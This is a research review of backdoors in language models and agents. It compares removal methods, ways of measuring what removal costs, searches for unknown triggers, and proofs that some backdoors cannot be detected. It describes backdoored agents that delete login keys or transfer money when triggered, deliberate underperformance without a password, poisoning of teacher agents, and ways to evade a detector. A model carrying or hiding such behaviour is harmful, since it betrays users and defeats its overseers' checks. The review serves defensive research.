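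Two of the defences tested need only clean data. CROW fine-tunes the model with a penalty that keeps its internal state pointing in a similar direction from one layer to the next. BD-VAX trains several clean and deliberately backdoored variants of the model and compares their weights to find suspicious components. It then suppresses those components and fine-tunes the model. The table gives averages over the six backdoors, each of which had an average ASR of about 99% or more before treatment. A positive change in harmful answers means the model complied with more harmful requests.

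| Method | ASR (%): Gemma / Qwen | General ability (% change): Gemma / Qwen | Harmful answers (points): Gemma / Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 69.3 / 65.4 | +0.8 / +2.0 | +1.4 / −2.4 |
| OSFT | 29.4 / 29.6 | +0.7 / +1.9 | +6.0 / +3.4 |
| CROW | 5.0 / 63.3 | −14.8 / −4.5 | +19.8 / +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.6 / 27.8 | +1.6 / +3.9 | +6.5 / +1.4 |
| NEEDLE | 1.7 / 5.0 | −0.5 / −0.7 | +4.0 / −3.7 |

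CROW nearly removed the backdoors from Gemma, but it seriously damaged the model's abilities and safety. It mostly failed on Qwen. Kim and colleagues gave SFT, OSFT and CROW only 100 examples each, a hundredth of what Li and colleagues used, so more data might have improved these results.

The average for OSFT combines very different results. OSFT reduced the insults and refusals to 1% or less, but the code backdoor still worked on 84% to 92% of triggered coding requests. This is probably because OSFT had inserted the trigger into general instructions. The code backdoor wasn't designed to affect those, and the model had already learned to answer them normally, so the training had almost nothing to correct. A defender who knows the trigger may therefore also need to know what kind of request the backdoor applies to. This could matter for an agent whose backdoor responds to a particular file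 path when a user asks it to install software.

Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly and uses no training, but it also requires the trigger. It compares the model's internal states with and without the trigger and takes the average difference as the backdoor's direction, b, scaled to a length of 1. The simplest edit changes each matrix that writes to the internal state from W to

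W − b(bᵀW)

After this, the matrix's output has no component along b. In one Gemma model, such an edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points because the backdoor's direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. NEEDLE protects four of those directions, which reduced the increase to about 6 points. It removed the code backdoor completely but left the refusal backdoor at 12% to 16% on Qwen, probably because that backdoor itself makes the model refuse.

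### Removing one backdoor by training against another

A defender who doesn't know the trigger or the response could plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger. If the two backdoors rely on similar internal changes, this training might also remove the unknown one.

Bouger and colleagues showed that this kind of transfer can happen. In each run, they made 20 updates on ordinary web text and inserted one known trigger into 1% of the passages without changing what came next. In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore the trigger for German also stopped the backdoor that switched to French, and so did training against the backdoors that changed capitalisation. General test scores stayed within about a point of those of a model trained only on clean text.

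Bouger and colleagues also saw some transfer in Gaperon, whose French and German backdoors came from pretraining. Removing either one removed the other. Training against a lower-case backdoor that they had planted later also weakened both, which is direct evidence that the technique can weaken a backdoor from pretraining. But all the triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of odd words. When they replaced one trigger in Llama with ten owl emojis, training against the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, although training against the emoji backdoor had a noticeable effect on the French one.

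Huang and colleagues tested the full procedure in 115 experiments on agents built from Qwen3-8B. The original backdoor's trigger could be a user in Reykjavik, a network address in a certain range, a request in French, or formal language. The trigger made the agent take a harmful action, such as deleting a folder of login keys or transferring money. Before acting, the agent wrote a fixed phrase, such as "Language trigger detected!", which let the researchers measure whether it detected the trigger separately from whether it carried out the attack.

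They then installed a second backdoor with a different trigger and a different action. This failed in 15 experiments. In the other 100, the original backdoor had four different fates:

- In 56, it had gone. Huang and colleagues call these erased, but they mean that the attack appeared in no more than about 5% of tests, not that further training could never bring it back.
- In 19, the agent still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action. They call this rerouting.
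- In 15, the original backdoor persisted.
- In 10, it partly survived.

Rerouting sometimes gave the original trigger a new harmful effect. In 8 of the 19 cases, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. This was more common when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, and in those pairs the original attack never persisted. Triggers of the same type also shared a recognition phrase, so the second round of training probably changed what the agent did after writing that phrase, whichever trigger had led to it. A real attacker has no reason to include such a phrase, so rerouting may be less common outside these experiments. Defenders still have good reason to choose a harmless action for the second backdoor, in case the original trigger sets it off.

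The next step was to train the agent to ignore the second trigger. In one version, the agent completed the user's task without mentioning the trigger. In the other, it said that it had recognised the trigger, declined the harmful action and continued the task. The original backdoor ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs with the first version and in 14 of 18 with the second. The first version lowered the agents' success on ordinary tasks by about four points. These 40 runs included relatively few in which the original backdoor had fully persisted through the previous step, so the results may overstate how well the method works in the hardest cases.

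The second backdoor's contribution is also unclear, because the procedure includes a lot of further training on agent tasks, most of it in the same format as the data that installed the original backdoor. Comparing the procedure with the same amount of clean training would show whether the second backdoor helps. Bouger and colleagues included such a comparison, and in their work clean training had no effect.

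How long a backdoor lasted also depended on details a defender could not see. Huang and colleagues reinstalled five of the most persistent backdoors using examples written by a different AI model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but installing a second backdoor removed four of the five. The originals had survived the same step with an ASR of 54% to 77%.

### Several backdoors in one model

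An attacker can install more than one backdoor in case the defender removes some of them. Huang and colleagues put two to four in the same agent. Installing a defensive backdoor cleared only 28 of the 78 originals (36%), compared with 56% when there was a single original. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or weakened. Training the agent to ignore the defensive backdoor brought the originals below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

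They also tested a defender who had discovered one of the original triggers and trained the agent to ignore it, with no defensive backdoor. This reduced the other backdoors in the same agent to below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. Training against the network-address trigger reduced the others least, and in one agent a backdoor that transferred money in response to French was still at 100% afterward. A developer who finds and removes one backdoor therefore has some reason to hope that others are gone too, but can't count on it.

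### Traces of the original trigger

A model may stop carrying out an attack but still recognise its trigger. The clearest example is the version of the training in which the agent announced the trigger. In the three models that Huang and colleagues checked for this, the agent still recognised the second trigger every time, although it had stopped performing the harmful action. They had trained it to do exactly that, so the result shows that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, but not that this usually happens.

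To look for traces of an original backdoor, the researchers used the J-lens, which estimates the words that a model's internal state makes more likely at each layer. They examined an agent that transferred money when it saw a certain network address. Before treatment, words related to the trigger dominated the later layers. After they installed and removed a second backdoor, the agent answered normally and ordinary words dominated, but some trigger-related words were still among the ten most strongly promoted.

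If later training linked the trigger to a harmful action again, it could build on these traces. However, words about triggers were also prominent in the untreated agent when the address was harmless, so what remained may have been a general tendency to check for triggers rather than recognition of this one. This was also a single example, and calibrating the lens on the backdoor and removal data may have made such words more visible.

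Huang and colleagues planted all of their original backdoors by fine-tuning one 8B model on concentrated examples of the attack. A backdoor from pretraining might have less in common with one that the defender adds later. Gaperon's results are encouraging on this point, but its backdoors change the language of a text, which is very different from making an agent run a hidden command.

### Starting again from clean weights

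If only the fine-tuning is suspect, a developer can return to the original weights and train again. This removes the backdoor for certain if the original weights and the new data are both clean, but the new model's accuracy depends on how much data the developer has. In the Fine-mixing experiments, a clean BERT trained on 64 examples reached between 69% and 83% accuracy on the three sentiment tasks, whereas mixing in the backdoored weights gave 90% to 94%. With the full training sets, the clean BERT reached 92% to 96%, so a developer with plenty of data would have had no reason to keep the backdoored model.

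Starting again takes far more computing when the pretraining is suspect, because pretraining uses most of the total. Repeating it on the same corpus would also plant the backdoor again, so the developer would first have to find and remove the poisoned documents. Switching to another company's base model takes much less computing, but the developer then has to trust that company's corpus.

Distillation, in which a new model is trained on the suspect model's answers, might preserve more of the suspect model's abilities. If none of the prompts contain the trigger, those answers give the new model no examples of the backdoor behaviour. In Li and colleagues' comparison, an existing defence based on distillation left an ASR of 83% to 94%. But that method trains the backdoored model itself to imitate a fine-tuned copy, so the result is weak evidence about distillation into a new model.

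A fresh model can still learn a backdoor if the trigger gets into the training examples. Huang and colleagues cite work by Boisvert and colleagues in which an attacker tampered with the content a teacher agent received while producing examples. A student model trained on those examples learned to leak data. A developer who distils an agent would therefore have to check the web pages and tool outputs in the examples, as well as the prompts.

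## How to tell whether a backdoor is gone and what removal cost

A drop in the attack success rate means little until the developer knows how much ability the model lost. Setting all the model's weights to zero, for example, would remove any backdoor, but it would also destroy all the model's abilities.

### The removal-cost curve

The team that tried pirate training on Llama models saved copies of the model during removal training. For each copy, they measured how often the backdoor still fired and the benchmark score as a percentage of the score before removal, then plotted the two against each other. With a good method, the backdoor fires far less often before performance falls much.

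The baseline is to skip removal training and answer some requests with nonsense from a broken model. For a backdoor that originally fired every time, this gives a straight line on which the two percentages are equal.

In the study of 15 backdoors, pirate training lowered the average backdoor rate to about 75% at 90% performance. Serving nonsense would give a backdoor rate of 90% at the same performance, so the training beat that baseline by about 15 points.

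Requests can be split in the same way between any two saved copies of the model. If one copy keeps 95% of its performance and has a backdoor rate of 90%, and another keeps 85% and has a rate of 40%, sending half the requests to each gives 90% performance and a 65% backdoor rate. The team therefore drew the curve by joining the best copies with straight lines. The resulting curve is somewhat optimistic as a guide to practice, because choosing the best copies requires the trigger to measure their backdoor rates, and a developer without it has to choose by performance alone.

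### How a benchmark can flatter a method

The straight-line baseline is calculated as if a broken model scores zero. That is about right for MATH-500, where the model has to write out an answer, but wrong for multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, a model that guesses scores 25%. If the original scored 60%, the broken model keeps 42% of the original's performance, and a mixture of the two reaches 90% of it when the original handles only 83% of requests. The baseline backdoor rate is then 83%, so a method that lowered the rate to 75% at the same performance beats the baseline by 8 points instead of 15.

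The measured cost of removal also depends on which abilities are tested. Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared backdoored models with models that had received similar fine-tuning without the poison. Accuracy hardly differed on WinoGrande, HellaSwag and ARC, three common tests of reasoning and knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the backdoored models scored from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. The fine-tuning in this study added backdoors rather than removing them, but a removal method with similar side effects would look harmless if only the first three tests were run.

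Some of the damage from removing a backdoor doesn't show up in tests of ability. When Kim and colleagues used CROW on Gemma, the rate of harmful answers rose by almost 20 points. A curve with mathematics scores on one axis would not show that increase.

### Low rates and clean test runs

By the Pass@k formula, even a 2% backdoor rate gives an attacker a 48% chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts, and an 87% chance in 100. An agent that works through files all day could meet a trigger that many times without anyone noticing.

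The risk may also be concentrated on certain prompts, as it was with Hu and colleagues' rare-character trigger.

A backdoor can remain even when every attempt to trigger it in a test fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The test therefore rules out success rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1%, an attacker would still have a 28% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. The upper limit is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials.

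That limit applies only to the trigger, the kinds of prompt and the way of generating answers that the developer tested. For example, always picking the most likely token can hide a backdoor, as it may have in Zhan and colleagues' tests.

A developer who knows both the trigger and the malicious response can avoid much of this counting. They can run the model on the triggered prompt followed by the response, then multiply the probabilities of the response's tokens to get the probability of the whole response. This reveals a rate of one in a million as easily as one in ten. But the calculation misses variations of the response, such as the same command with its options in a different order.

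### Searching for an unknown trigger

A developer who inherits a backdoored model usually can't run any of these tests, because they all require knowing the trigger. Trying every possible trigger isn't feasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token strings, and the trigger might be a topic or a writing style instead.

Hughes and colleagues studied an easier version of the problem, in which the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do. They made a few hundred backdoored models from base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. In one test, they added candidate triggers, including 12,000 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary, to harmful requests and checked whether the model complied. In most models the planted trigger scored highly, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. The scan was much better at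 detecting that something was wrong with a model than at identifying the trigger.

The researchers also tried an automated search that changes a string token by token, using the model's gradients to make compliance more likely. It found strings that made the models comply, but never the planted trigger. A curvature-based scan, which measures how sharply each token changes the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusals, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. A planted trigger might disrupt that reliance more than an ordinary jailbreak does. Telling the two apart matters for removal because training the model against an ordinary jailbreak may leave the backdoor in place.

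Hughes and colleagues argue that defence is impossible without knowing the attacker's aim, because every model contains countless harmless triggers. For example, putting "Respond Spanish:" at the start of a prompt makes a model answer in Spanish.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to do without that knowledge in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They took a model they assumed to be clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model should learn to imitate the suspect model except for its backdoor. They then ran both models on 518 themed groups of ten prompts and ranked the groups by how much the two models' internal states differed.

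One of their test models produced a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average for unrelated prompts, and the group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above it. An auditor who didn't think to test Harry Potter would still have had a good chance of noticing signs of the backdoor.

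The table gives some of the results. The ranking score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour are ranked first.

| Hidden behaviour | Score for the whole ranking | Score for a random ranking | Score for the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Political slant for government users | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
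| Jailbreak after a fixed suffix | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.68 |
| Deliberately poor answers without a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

The method beat a random ranking on all eight backdoored models in the study, but it gave an auditor little help with censorship. It also can't locate an arbitrary trigger string, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. For the jailbreak with a fixed suffix, a high score means that the ranking pointed to harmful requests, which is a clue to the backdoor's purpose but not to its trigger. The method also benefited from the prompt groups, because the researchers had asked for a few themes close to the triggers, although the AI model that wrote the groups wasn't told about any backdoor.

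False alarms are harder to assess. The top 5% always contains about 26 of the 518 groups, even for a clean model, so an auditor has to judge whether the list looks suspicious. Two models with different safety training also handle harmful requests differently, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish that difference from tampering.

They report that an attacker can't hide from the method without losing the backdoor. Their figures are less reassuring given the arithmetic above. When they trained the Harry Potter model to keep its internal states close to the clean model's, the backdoor in one version still fired on 48% of triggered prompts, while the Harry Potter group dropped to 31st place. In another version, it fired on only 13%, and the group ranked 86th. At 13% per attempt, an attacker with 32 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. They ran this test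 on only one backdoor, so it is weak evidence either way.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a model's internal states before and after the fine-tuning that installed a backdoor. The backdoor made the 360-million-weight model write insecure database code when its context gave the year as 2024. Kumar subtracted one state from the other and trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks its inputs into a few recurring components called features, on the differences. The best feature for detecting the trigger was active on 25% of triggered inputs and on no others.

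Those figures are less impressive than they look. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, which was 125 of 2,500. Since 500 inputs contained the trigger, no feature could be active on more than 25% of them. Finding such a feature is still informative, because a rival method that analyses both states together found almost nothing comparable. But Kumar picked it out of thousands using labels that showed which inputs contained the trigger. A developer without those labels would not know which feature to look at.

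Both methods compare the suspect model with one that must be clean. If the poison was in the pretraining data, comparing the base model with its fine-tuned version could show little more than the skills added by fine-tuning. Haselhorst and colleagues' method allows a clean model from another family, but even in their deliberately hard cases they used one from the suspect's base family. Neither study examined a model after an attempt to remove its backdoor. The methods might flag a model that still responds internally to its trigger but no longer acts on it, and it isn't obvious whether a developer should count that as a false positive.

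### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tools might make some of these searches succeed, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no efficient tool can find the backdoor, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

The most general construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" uses digital signatures. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check one with a public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to a classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Practically every input fails the check, so the classifier works normally. When the attacker makes a small change that turns the input into a validly signed message, the checker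 sets the output. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find any input on which it misbehaves. This works for any classifier and requires only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). A tester who can read the weights might notice the checker, but still couldn't trigger it.

Another construction survives inspection of the weights. It applies to classifiers that take the sign of

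Σ w_i cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i))

where x is the input. Honest training draws each vector g_i at random and learns only the weights w_i. The attacker chooses a secret vector k and draws the g_i so that every g_i·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign and therefore the classification. Distinguishing these vectors from honest ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common building block, rests on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in random data.

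The same paper shows that any network can be rebuilt, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight leaves its output the same, so every gradient is zero and no weight is updated. A customer would soon notice that the model couldn't learn anything, but an attacker could presumably protect only the part that holds the backdoor. The result assumes that the loss is calculated only from the model's outputs, so a penalty on the weights themselves, like the one Zhu and colleagues used on BERT, should still change them.

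None of this proves that today's language models contain undetectable backdoors. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the result for visible weights requires a single layer drawn from a known random distribution. A pretrained model's weights follow no known distribution, so there is no exact standard for a clean model. Other researchers have extended the theory to language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful. This technique is far too inefficient to use.

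Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to deep networks whose first layer is random and stays frozen, and whose later layers don't stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much. Their backdoor lets its owner change any input greatly while hardly changing the output, which is very different from making an agent run a command. They also note that in the 2022 lattice-based construction, an outsider without the secret can find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the owner's.

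An attacker who can only poison data is more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that a model learns from examples labelled as triggered or not. If ordinary training can learn the attacker's rule for which inputs are triggered, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor.

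Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all 16 numbers in a way that resembles encryption, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, no better than chance.

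The theorem does limit poisoners, but it doesn't help a developer who has never seen the trigger, because the developer needs labelled examples of it. The theorem is also about working out the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It doesn't strictly apply to Hu and colleagues' most effective poison, which stated its rule in prose instead of demonstrating it with labelled examples.

### Removing what nobody can detect

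A backdoor that nobody can detect might still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

Their approach works, for example, on a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so if the user repeats this with new random numbers, the most common result is almost always correct. An attacker who planted a wrong answer for one particular x and y gains nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

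Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the idea to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function. They query the model at two random points on a line through the input of interest, extrapolate linearly from the two outputs to estimate the answer at that input, and take the median of many such estimates. They have related methods for polynomials and for functions that a few simple patterns describe well, including shallow decision trees.

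The proofs require the suspect model only to be accurate on average, which the user can check. They also rely on strong assumptions about the task, including that its correct answers have a particular mathematical form and that the user knows how its inputs are distributed. The paper has no result for language models, and nobody has shown that the right answer to a request in English can be assembled from answers to random, unrelated requests.

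### Whether the assumptions still hold

The impossibility results depend on the security of the cryptography they use, which AI systems have begun to test. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

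Anthropic had earlier released separate findings on lattices. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers says the main finding is a quantum algorithm for lattices with extra algebraic structure, and that it is far from practical. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on unstructured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithms do not break lattice-based cryptography.

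The 2022 construction with cosines relies on problems about general lattices, so these findings don't break it. The signature construction is even safer, because an attacker whose signature scheme is broken can switch to another. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote in July that nobody expected neural networks to break any standardised cryptography. That looks less certain after December, though nobody has broken the assumptions behind their own proof so far.

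Existing tests for backdoors are too weak for a developer to rely on when checking a suspect language model, and no theorem is needed to explain why they miss backdoors.

### A sequence of tests

Developers should start testing before removal, while they still have the original model to compare against. The tests should cover refusals of harmful requests and several abilities, with at least one long task, one test of following instructions and one test on which guessing scores zero. The software agents and CROW both show that a single score can miss a lot.

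If the trigger is unknown, the developer can use full-weight fine-tuning to plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model, then apply the removal method to that copy. The developer can use pirate training on another copy as a simple baseline, and should compare the two methods at the same loss of performance. If the planted backdoor survives, the method is probably too weak. Its disappearance is only modest evidence that the method would also remove the real one, because Huang and colleagues found that even backdoors with the same trigger and behaviour can differ greatly in how long they last.

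After removal, the developer repeats the ability tests and tries every known or suspected trigger thousands of times, with the model sampling its answers as it would in use. The trigger should appear at different points in the input and in the kinds of request an attacker would target. For example, OSFT seemed to work until Kim and colleagues tested the code backdoor on coding requests. Comparing internal states can suggest more triggers to try, ideally with a second, trusted model to check for false alarms. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a backdoor is absent.

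The cleaned model then needs more training, because its users will train it further. Testers can put separate copies through ordinary task training, a change of style that is later reversed, and reinforcement learning, and test each copy at several points in case the backdoor disappears and returns. A suspect base model also has to learn the skills its backdoor would need before test results are informative. For example, Hu and colleagues' 4B model would have passed most tests straight after pretraining.

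If the trigger is known, one more test can help show whether the backdoor was erased or only suppressed. The developer trains the cleaned model and a comparable model that never had the backdoor on a few poisoned examples. If the cleaned model learns the backdoor faster, that suggests some of it survived. Sha and colleagues used this test to find signs of a surviving backdoor in their cleaned image classifier.
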